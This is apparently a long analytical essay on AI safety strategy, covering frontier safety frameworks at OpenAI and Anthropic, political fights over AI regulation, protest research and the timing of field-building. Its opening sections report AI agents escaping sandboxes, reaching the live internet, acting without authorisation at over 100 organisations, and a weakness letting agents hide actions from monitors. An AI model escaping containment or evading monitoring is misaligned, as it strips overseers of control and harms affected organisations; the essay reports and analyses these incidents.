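OpenAI named both causes of the August pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Heath's TIME article, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), emphasised the escape of an unreleased model from its sandbox, the isolated system in which it was running. The attack probably explains why the two-week pause covered other models that OpenAI meant to release as well as Astra. If OpenAI had been responding only to its framework, it could have stopped work on Astra alone.

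The September pause began less than three weeks after OpenAI classified Astra as Critical and strengthened its protections. A research model still got limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI then had teams of agents attack its defences. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before resuming training. The pause therefore did some good, but it followed a breach that the existing safeguards had failed to prevent.

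Outside pressure may also have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI and its competitors were under increased scrutiny after several such escapes. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The need to reassure that many organisations gives a company good reason to pause, whether or not its framework requires it.

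On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Monitoring is central to the safeguards OpenAI uses for Critical models, so a framework that requires it offers much less protection if agents can switch it off.

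OpenAI's practice has continued to change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company also prepares safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its intended use. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back.

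This looks more like the restraint METR had in mind, but OpenAI dates the changes from the Hugging Face attack, not from a model reaching a threshold. In August, OpenAI had announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, just as its models were reaching the levels the framework was written for. The new version could be stricter or looser. Either way, a company can rewrite its limits when they start to matter, as Anthropic had done six months earlier.

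### Anthropic withdraws its pledge

Anthropic had long promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its policy, published on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally" (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, 2026).

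Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving either a model that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or an AI-driven doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk better than Anthropic has. Neither promise applies in a close race between companies with uneven safeguards. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

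The doubling threshold is narrower than it sounds, because Anthropic decided in July that progress must speed up overall to cross it. Suppose that AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace, but AI tools keep it steady. The tools would be doubling the pace compared with what people could manage alone, but this would not cross the threshold.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could not establish whether models had crossed a threshold. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this doesn't prove that they would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. One company might also be unable to achieve the highest levels of security. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which says that protection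 against the most capable states is not currently possible and will probably need help from national security agencies. Finally, Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the danger became clearer, but American politics had turned against regulation.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes a further problem with the old policy. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because it might then have to pay for very costly safeguards or pause. Removing those consequences could make the company more honest in its risk reports, which it now promises to publish every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

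Anthropic's main argument is that if it paused while competitors continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This resembles the reasoning that Ngo imagined Anthropic's leaders using to avoid a costly pause. The argument could be correct, but every leading company can say the same about the others, and if they all do, none will stop. Anthropic has partly acknowledged this danger by requiring approval from its board and an independent trust for any risk report that relies heavily on the argument. It also admits that the situation it describes has not yet arisen.

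Anthropic's supporters dispute that it broke a promise. Holden Karnofsky, who once sat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy, later joined Anthropic and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the policy included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other companies did not adopt similar ones. But he concedes that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic is responsible for that. A commenter on the LessWrong post said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the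 commitments.

If the commenter's memory is right, the warning in the document did little to correct what staff were telling people. Some of those people may have joined Anthropic or defended it because they believed it would stop when necessary.

### "Have we already lost?"

Anthropic's rewrite was a setback for a wider strategy. *Have we already lost?*, published in three parts in April 2026 by someone who co-wrote METR's proposal, describes the strategy he had believed in two years earlier and what had become of it.

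The plan in 2024 was to buy time, use it to get help from AI, and turn that help into lasting solutions. Conditional commitments would buy time by stopping companies when their models became truly dangerous. If that failed, a company that cared about safety might get far enough ahead to slow down for some months. Researchers would meanwhile learn to control AI systems that could double or triple their productivity. Their control methods did not have to work on much more powerful systems, because the AI systems they controlled would help develop better methods. People put the least effort into turning that help into lasting solutions, and many hoped to improvise this step.

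Safety advocates committed heavily to this plan. They joined Anthropic, built tests for dangerous abilities, and developed ways of controlling existing models. One commenter objected that the plan belonged to a group around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and that others in the field had been working to keep other strategies going. The plan's failure therefore does not mean that everything the movement tried has failed.

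In the second part of the series, the METR co-author concludes that voluntary commitments by individual companies seem unlikely to hold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted looser conditions than Anthropic did. Many other companies' policies never mention withdrawing a model, and he thinks xAI has plausibly violated its own policy. AI has advanced quickly enough that he can't rule out almost fully automated programming by 2028. The more ambitious attempts to solve alignment have not produced major results, and the US government is openly hostile to AI safety.

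He adds that Anthropic now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, so the field depends on one company's judgement. A commenter called this an exaggeration, since many safety organisations have nothing to do with Anthropic. Others thought it plausible for technical work, because the behaviours most worth studying often appear only in the largest models.

His answer to the question in the title is still no. In the third part, he points out that almost nobody wants to die because of AI, and that the American public is deeply sceptical of it, although mostly because of jobs and electricity. Government institutes and most company safety teams have survived. Anthropic has kept up with OpenAI despite having less computing power, so a safety-minded company might still gain a useful lead. He also thinks simple alignment and control methods have worked on more capable models than some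 people expected.

The last of these reasons has weakened since April, when he wrote that models were bad at acting covertly and had not deliberately sabotaged AI companies' work. The July attack on Hugging Face was the sort of coordinated misbehaviour that the simple methods were supposed to prevent, though it was not sabotage of OpenAI's research. But he also expected concrete incidents to make people more reasonable about the danger than abstract arguments had, and OpenAI's response to the attack fits that prediction.

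### Did frameworks crowd out a plainer warning?

Habryka thinks the frameworks did harm even before Anthropic loosened its policy, because people working on AI policy in 2024 and 2025 concentrated on evaluations and company commitments when they should have been telling politicians directly that AI could kill everyone. He says almost every policymaker he has seen think seriously about this risk comes to believe that preventing superintelligence is essential. A policymaker who believes this could support many measures that slow AI down, including legal liability for harm, taxes on chips and limits on new data centres.

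He believes that METR, Apollo and similar groups became the most prestigious places to work in AI safety largely because of the case for if-then commitments. At first he also claimed that most of the field's serious work had served the frameworks. When challenged, he withdrew that claim and guessed that Anthropic's policy was responsible for about 15–20% of the work at the company.

A defender of the frameworks replied that interest in evaluations came first and that the tests are useful without any commitment attached. The defender also argued that deliberate attempts to slow AI down had made almost no progress, whereas testing for dangerous abilities and adding suitable safeguards had influenced both companies and laws, such as SB 53 and the EU code. Habryka answered that no legislature had adopted a true if-then rule, in which a dangerous test result triggers government action, and that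 the EU's AI Act regulates companies directly.

Both are partly right. SB 53 requires companies to publish and follow a framework but doesn't require them to stop at any level of danger, so the laws adopted the documentation side of if-then commitments more fully than the central promise to stop. But Habryka's alternative also lacks a clear success to compare with them. The choice between testing models and warning politicians may also be less stark than he suggests, since AISI does both.

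### Success, failure or false reassurance?

The companies that already cared most about safety wrote the strictest frameworks, so the frameworks' effect is hard to isolate. Anthropic would probably have added more safeguards than xAI even if neither had published a policy. Comparing how one company treats different models avoids some of this difficulty, and OpenAI's stricter monitoring of Astra is good evidence that its framework changed what it did. The frameworks have had modest success in getting companies to adopt safeguards they can afford. The AI safety movement deserves much of the credit, since METR and Anthropic designed the template that others copied.

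Frontier safety frameworks have mostly failed so far to stop companies. Anthropic withdrew the most important commitment, to pause when safety became too expensive, because it expected that being the only company to keep it might be too costly. The promise could have backfired if people who trusted it would otherwise have won stronger laws or refused to help build Anthropic's models. The commenter's conversations with Anthropic staff show that the promise did reassure people, but nobody has shown that this changed enough decisions to outweigh the safeguards.

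The evidence of restraint would be much stronger if a company held back a profitable model for months because of a threshold it had set in advance, while a competitor released a similar one. The closest case so far is OpenAI's decision to give up its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But OpenAI has since sold GPT-6.2 Astra, and it has not shown that it made the decision because of a threshold rather than the summer's incidents.

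## Did public campaigns and political fights provoke a damaging backlash?

Habryka would have preferred advocates to tell politicians plainly that AI could kill everyone. Some advocates had been saying so publicly since 2023, and critics argue that they mainly made powerful enemies. The industry did fight back, and its largest political network spent at least $54 million on the 2026 congressional elections. But AI companies and their investors had strong reasons to fight regulation whoever proposed it. Some campaigns that at first seemed to be clear defeats also looked better by late 2026. The attempt to remove Altman is the most likely to have done harm.

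| Episode | Aim | Backlash | Early verdict | Verdict in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Charges of posturing and hype | No company paused | Failed, but the idea has gained support |
| Removal of Altman, 2023 | Replace a chief executive whom the board distrusted | Staff revolt; Altman's return | Failed | Failed, and may have backfired |
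| SB 1047, 2024 | Make developers of the largest models prevent catastrophes | Lobbying by companies and investors; a veto | Failed | Partly succeeded through SB 53 |
| State AI laws, 2025–26 | Regulate AI companies state by state | Industry-funded political committees | The author of New York's law lost a primary | The committees lost most of their riskiest contests |

### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but no company paused. Altman said the following month that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, so a pause might have changed little there.

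Six months after the letter, Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the organisers had failed to win a pause but might be succeeding in a longer effort to slow AI down. Polls showed that voters were worried about AI, the White House had persuaded companies to make safety commitments, and Britain was about to hold its summit. Max Tegmark, who helped to organise the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies. This claim suited him after the pause failed, but it is plausible because competing companies were unlikely to stop in response to a petition.

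Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the organisers were "virtue signaling" and had lost credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Other critics accused the signatories of making language models sound more powerful than they were. This charge is close to the backfire narrative, since exaggerated warnings can attract investors. However, ChatGPT was already hugely popular, so investors had little need of a petition to learn that AI mattered.

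A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, who organised it with Tegmark, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that companies had if anything sped up, but that governments had become much more active. He cited Biden's executive order, the Bletchley summit and the European Union's AI Act. The letter deserves little credit for the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. Two months later, Tyler Cowen declared the whole safety movement dead. "It was a bad idea, and it got nowhere," he wrote in a column quoted in Desmond's *Is the AI Safety Movement, Said to be Dead, Coming Back?*

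Cowen was right that nobody had paused, but he declared the idea dead too early. In June 2026 the Internet Governance Project (2026), which pointed out that humans were still around three years after the letter, complained that Anthropic had revived the call for a pause. In the next few months, many employees and several heads of AI companies called for slowing some or all AI development. The 2023 letter may have made the idea familiar, but more capable models and the attack on Hugging Face are more obvious reasons for the change. There is also little sign that the letter made anyone build AI faster. The letter didn't backfire just because it failed at its stated aim, and it may have done some good.

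### The removal of Altman

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he had his job back within five days. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors with ties to effective altruism, lost their seats.

The directors may not have been trying to reduce AI risk. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said they had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. Toner gave a fuller explanation in 2024, when, according to Desmond, she said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about formal safety processes. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, later testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

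These accounts make the directors' reasons look better than they did in November 2023, but they don't change the results. Safety advocates lost two votes on the board, and OpenAI's staff and investors came to see directors like Toner as a threat to the company. Six months later, OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team. If the board had not fired Altman, Toner and McCauley might still have been on the board to object.

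But they may have had little power to lose. The New York Times reported that Altman had already tried to push Toner off the board over a research paper she had co-written. Employees and investors overruled the board in five days, so it would also have struggled to stop a dangerous and profitable model. The attempt may therefore have revealed the board's weakness more than it caused it.

In June 2024 nine current and former OpenAI employees published a letter saying that the company had a culture of recklessness and silenced people who left. Desmond writes that Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had put $1.7 million in shares at risk by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI. SB 53 later legally protected employees who report serious dangers. The failed dismissal may have encouraged some of this, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues had grievances of their own.

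### SB 1047 and its successor

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety helped sponsor it. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes and be able to shut the models down, and it would have allowed the state to sue developers over serious harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost rather than how people used them.

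By October 2024 the campaign had produced no law, united companies that normally compete, and split California's Democrats, so it looked like a damaging mistake. But when Newsom issued the veto, he also asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener used their report to write SB 53, the transparency law that Newsom signed exactly one year after the veto. In November 2026 Wiener won a seat in Congress.

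SB 1047 probably helped SB 53, because without it Newsom would have had no veto to explain and less reason to consult the experts. The main counterargument is that advocates might have won something like SB 53 a year earlier if they had asked for less. That is possible, but OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz later supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to Fortune (2025), so they might well have fought a modest bill in 2024 too.

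### The committees against AI regulation

A super PAC is an American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, a network of these committees, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Public First, a rival network with substantial support from Anthropic, wants stricter rules.

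Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a committee the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Fairshake spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio and claimed credit when he lost, which taught other politicians to fear it. Leading the Future chose to make an example of Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act. He was running in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan and was the only candidate the AI network had opposed by then, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

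Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June 2026, by about 35% to 39%. The network had spent more than $8 million against Bores, but that money may not have decided the race. The retiring congressman and the state's governor had endorsed Lasher, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave at least $10 million to support him. Committees that favoured AI safety spent more than $19 million to support Bores, so the two sides had similar resources.

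Bores's chances improved after the attack began. When Leading the Future entered the race, his chances on the prediction market Kalshi were 10%, compared with 61% for Lasher. On the day before the vote, they were 31% and 68%. The attacks brought Bores national publicity and money from sympathisers, but nobody can separate their effect from that of the $19 million. Poll results also varied with who paid for them. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that in March a Public First poll had put Bores first with 20%, while one from Leading the Future gave him 11%.

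The victory hurt the winners. OpenAI employees objected, and Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million. He told colleagues in September that the network had become "so much of a distraction", according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*. Meanwhile, opponents of the industry had started another committee, Guardrails Alliance. The two main networks then withdrew from most close contests. Shortly before the November election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

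The November results, from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, seem at first to favour the industry.

| Network | Spending | Candidates who won seats in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races still undecided |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 (59%) |

Committees can raise these win rates by backing candidates who are already likely to win. A committee that backed 40 certain winners and lost all eight of its close races could claim a success rate of 83%. Fairshake claimed about 92%, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Brown, whose defeat had made Fairshake's reputation, won back a Senate seat in 2026 although the crypto industry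 spent $64 million to stop him.

Leading the Future did no better in its riskier races. A group closely linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, where Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Graham lost, as did two candidates the network supported, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana. The network had counted Buckhout's primary victory among its successes in the spring, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

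Two candidates who had written state AI laws did better than Bores. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's law, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. But safety advocates can't claim most of the credit for the industry's bad night. Democrats won across the country, and most of the Republicans whom either network had supported in the closest races lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Stan, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* describes candidates in Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin who campaigned against the centres. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, but someone who is angry about electricity prices may have no opinion on whether AI could escape human control.

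The networks may still get the AI policy they paid for. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate", so its opponents need only 41 senators to block a bill. But the politicians they support don't always side with them. The network spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won Florida's election for governor and then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. The elections can't settle how the committees will affect AI risk, because that will depend on which laws Congress passes or blocks.

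### Would the industry have fought anyway?

The leaders of Leading the Future, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, presented it as a response to campaigners. According to Fortune, they spoke of "a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" and called their network the counterforce. Its choice of target is consistent with this account, since attacking a politician who had written a safety law warned others not to write one. The network also started less than two months after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, which would have been an easier way for the industry to prevent them.

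But the donors also had a lot of money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz has billions of dollars invested in AI start-ups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Federal rules could cut profits by slowing the release of new models, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Meta, which makes its own AI models, set aside $65 million for separate committees focused on state elections.

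The crypto industry built Fairshake once regulators threatened its profits, even though no movement was warning that cryptocurrency might cause human extinction. AI companies would face demands for regulation over jobs, children, electricity and copyright even if nobody had worried about superintelligence, so they would probably have built something like Leading the Future within a few years. Safety advocates may have led them to build it sooner, and largely determined whom it attacked first.

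The same reasoning applies to Trump, whose hostility The Dossier blamed on overreach by safety advocates. In September 2026, just after meeting some of the AI industry's leaders, he said the industry needed no government guardrails and should police itself. The advocacy group Public Citizen calculated that these executives had together given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects associated with him, according to Common Dreams. Trump may sincerely dislike the advocates' message, but he had other reasons to side with the companies.

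The spending only weakly supports the argument that campaigners made AI a partisan issue sooner than necessary. Both networks backed candidates from both parties, and until September they had spent more on Democrats than on Republicans. The November results may change that, since Democrats now have evidence that attacking the AI industry wins votes.

### The gains that campaigners claim

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Activist groups had organised hundreds of phone calls to congressional staff, and some of their supporters count the vote as a victory for open campaigning. It is one of the clearest successes against the industry, but the margin makes it look bigger than it was, because Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion, voted with the majority after a compromise collapsed.

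Safety campaigners also had many allies. Republican governors wanted to keep their states' powers, child-protection groups wanted to regulate chatbots, and musicians in Tennessee wanted to keep a law against imitations of their voices. Without the safety groups, the moratorium would probably still have failed, though perhaps by a smaller margin or after further concessions. The victory was also incomplete. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and some of Leading the Future's candidates want Congress to override those laws.

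In Britain, PauseAI persuaded 60 parliamentarians to sign a letter in August 2025 accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the safety promises it had made in Seoul. Another group, ControlAI, won the support of more than 50 lawmakers for its own campaign. The campaigners approached these politicians and supplied the text, and the politicians would probably not have acted without them. This makes the campaigns' effect easier to identify than in most of these cases. But the effect is small, because 60 people are about 4% of the two Houses of Parliament and signing a letter is a small commitment.

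In July 2026, about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that is harder for the industry to dismiss. They asked the US government to slow the automation of AI research, which is the work many of them do. Companies compete fiercely for such people, and the pressure that led Brockman to drop his donation suggests that executives listen when enough of them complain. Within two months, several company heads were also calling for a slower pace.

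Public campaigning may have contributed less to the employees' letter than field-building did. Some of the signatories probably entered AI companies through the fellowships and university groups that critics blame for supplying talent to the AI race. The July attack on Hugging Face gave company heads another reason for caution. If governments or companies slow the automation of research, historians will have to divide the credit between the letter and the attack. So far the US government has not done what the signatories asked.

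### Does protest backfire?

Psychologists have studied protest more carefully than anyone has studied AI campaigns. *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which people read about protesters who behaved more or less extremely. It defines extreme protests as those that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. Extreme actions reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and support for its cause in five.

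The effect appeared in movements as different as animal rights and opposition to abortion, and depended little on people's prior views of the issue. Readers considered the extreme actions immoral and so identified less with the protesters. Feinberg and his colleagues call the result a dilemma because disruptive protests also attract attention and pressure institutions. Their experiments measured public support and did not test whether the protesters achieved their goals.

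Unpopular protesters can still help other parts of their movement. For *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two experiments, on animal rights and climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. They told people about a moderate group that campaigned alongside a more radical one. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, because this made the moderates seem more reasonable. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

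A survey of real protests had a similar result. In November 2022, the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted traffic on the M25, London's orbital motorway, for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the disruption, and published the results in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose slightly, from about 50% to 53%. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protests, so other events that month could have contributed.

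Applied to AI, these studies give little support to the claim that the best-known campaigns turned the public against the cause, because an open letter and a state bill aren't disruptive in the way that blocking a road is. PauseAI makes a radical demand but mostly uses conventional tactics, so the experiments don't suggest that it will either repel people or make more moderate groups look reasonable. They also don't support the theory that SB 1047 helped SB 53 by making it look mild, although a governor comparing two bills may reason differently from a volunteer in an experiment.

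Public opinion has not shifted the way it would in a backlash either. A Pew survey that the Los Angeles Times cited in February 2026 found that 58% of American adults worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reported that 56% of voters in a November exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their decision. These polls asked different questions and can't show what the campaigns contributed, but a campaign that had badly damaged its own cause would have left more people against regulation. If there was a damaging backlash, it came from investors and politicians, whom none of these experiments studied.

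### Hunger strikes and threats

Some opponents of AI have gone beyond letters and lobbying to hunger strikes. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began one outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind's in London, The Verge reported. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if other companies did the same. Reichstadter's strike lasted about a month and Trazzi's about a week, and neither company agreed to their demands. A hunger strike endangers the striker rather than other people, so it is not extreme in the sense Feinberg and his colleagues used. The two men gained some publicity, and there is no evidence that they harmed their cause.

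Threats are different from public campaigns and political fights. WIRED reported that in November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after learning of a possible threat from a man formerly associated with Stop AI, a protest group. The group said it had cut ties with him and remained committed to non-violence. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says local disputes over data centres have also led to arrests and reports of threats. However, people in those disputes are often defending their neighbourhoods rather than trying to prevent a catastrophe.

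Violence could damage the movement much more than any of its petitions could. Feinberg's results suggest that it would reduce public support, and companies could use it to justify treating peaceful critics as a security problem. Simpson's experiments suggest that moderate groups might gain by contrast, but only if people could tell them apart from the attackers, and few people could explain the difference between Stop AI and PauseAI.

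## What would waiting have cost?

Early action did some harm, as its critics point out, but waiting until people agreed on what would help would have done harm too. Advocates who waited might have avoided some backfires, but they would have had far fewer trained people when ChatGPT appeared. The harm from delay differs greatly from one action to another. Recruiting late would have done a lot of harm, whereas Open Philanthropy could probably have postponed its grant to OpenAI with little harm.

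### Ord's reasons for working early or late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work on threats to humanity's survival. His main argument for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. People can't see clearly what form a distant threat will take, so someone may spend ten years on the wrong risk, the wrong part of the right risk, or a problem that ordinary AI researchers would have solved anyway. MIRI's critics would say its early mathematical research fits this description.

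Other kinds of work lose value when delayed. One is course setting, which means checking whether a movement is heading in the right direction and correcting it if not. Wei Dai tried this with MIRI in 2004. By his account, in 2013 MIRI still planned to build Friendly AI. If he had persuaded it to drop that plan in 2004, it would have had nine more years to work on something better. Skills are also useful for longer if people learn them sooner. AISI's staff, for instance, use what they learned from earlier hacking tests in later ones.

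Growth has the largest effect in Ord's account. He thought an extra hour of recruiting early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later, because recruits go on to recruit others. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes a career that followed this pattern. Somebody gave Gabriel Wu Ord's book *The Precipice* when he arrived at Harvard. Wu later ran the university's AI safety group, and he now works on alignment at OpenAI, which critics of AI companies might not count as a gain. Ord also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

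Finally, some work has to happen in sequence. Ord calls this serial depth and was less sure of its importance than of the rest. Marius Hobbhahn's path to founding Apollo Research is an example. In his first week at university in 2015, someone handed him Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He studied computer science and machine learning, began safety research on a grant in 2022, joined MATS in early 2023 and then started Apollo, in time for the Bletchley summit that November. If he had received the book three years later, he would probably still have been a student when the summit met.

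Ord concluded that a movement should begin by growing and setting its direction, then build flexible resources such as money and influence, and leave most specialist research until later. He guessed that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times as much. But he allowed that a movement may need some early research to learn whether a risk is real, win academic respect, or raise money.

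He also assumed there was plenty of time. A survey of 174 experts had recently given a median date of 2040 for an even chance of roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among the most eminent. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out to him that the danger might come sooner, when few people had worked on it and each extra researcher would count for more. That is a reason to do some research early as a hedge. Ord later argued in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates rather than wait for certainty.

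Ord's essay leaves out two things that matter for the backfire narrative. First, some researchers who found future AI too hard to study tried to bring it closer instead of waiting. *What just happened?* quotes Geoffrey Irving, from Mallaby's history, recalling that when OpenAI struggled to make its models follow instructions, the team decided to "just make the language models stronger". Second, Ord's estimates range from a tenth of the normal value to ten times it, but never fall below zero. If part of what a movement does is harmful, growth multiplies that harm too.

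### The price of starting three years late

Suppose a field of 100 people doubles every two years, which is slightly slower than AI safety has grown since 2017. The amount of work it does in *T* years, measured in person-years (one person working for one year), is

100 × (2 ÷ ln 2) × (2^(*T*/2) − 1)

In ten years, the field does about 8,900 person-years of work. If it starts three years late, it does only about 3,000 in the remaining seven years, a loss of two thirds.

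A field that starts three years late loses more than the about 530 person-years of work that an on-time field does in its first three years. It loses the three years in which it would have been biggest, and after ten years it has about 1,100 people instead of 3,200.

The table relaxes some of these assumptions. In every row, the calculation ends when dangerous AI arrives, which is after ten years except in the last row.

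| Scenario | Person-years of work | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Starts on time | 8,900 | None |
| Starts three years late | 3,000 | 67% |
| Starts three years late, but doubles every year in the last three years | 4,900 | 45% |
| Starts three years late, but dangerous AI arrives one year later | 4,300 | 52% |

The third row allows for a surge of interest like the one after ChatGPT, which can quickly bring in experienced people such as Hinton and Bengio, who needed no training programme. The late field catches up in size, reaching 3,200 people by the end, but it has still done little more than half as much work. Even this may be too optimistic, since new researchers need senior supervisors, who are already scarce and would have been scarcer after a later start.

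The last row covers the possibility that advocates sped up AI. If their silence would have slowed the companies, safety researchers would have had longer to work. They would have lost nothing if starting the field three years later had also delayed dangerous AI by three years. One commenter on Ngo's post estimated that the whole movement sped up AI by two to four years at most. If it did speed up AI by that much, waiting might have lost researchers almost nothing, although a three-year delay would probably have undone only part of the acceleration. If the movement sped up AI by only a few months, most of the loss would remain.

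Early workers may also have chosen the wrong problems. Suppose, in line with Ord's guess, that work done in the first five years is worth a tenth as much as later work. The field that starts on time then does the equivalent of 7,700 person-years of work and the late one does 2,700, so starting late still loses 65%. Most of the work happens near the end in both cases, so the case for an early start is almost as strong even if early research is nearly worthless, provided researchers can move to better problems. The case would be weaker if the founders passed their mistakes on to their recruits. McLean heard complaints about deference to a few leaders, so this may have happened to some extent.

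Person-years are also an imperfect measure of safety. If the benefit grows only with the square root of the work done, the three-year delay reduces it by 42% rather than 67%. But if dangerous AI arrives after five years instead of ten, which is the situation Cotton-Barratt wanted to insure against, the late field will have done nearly four-fifths less work than the field that started on time.

### Why waiting can still be right

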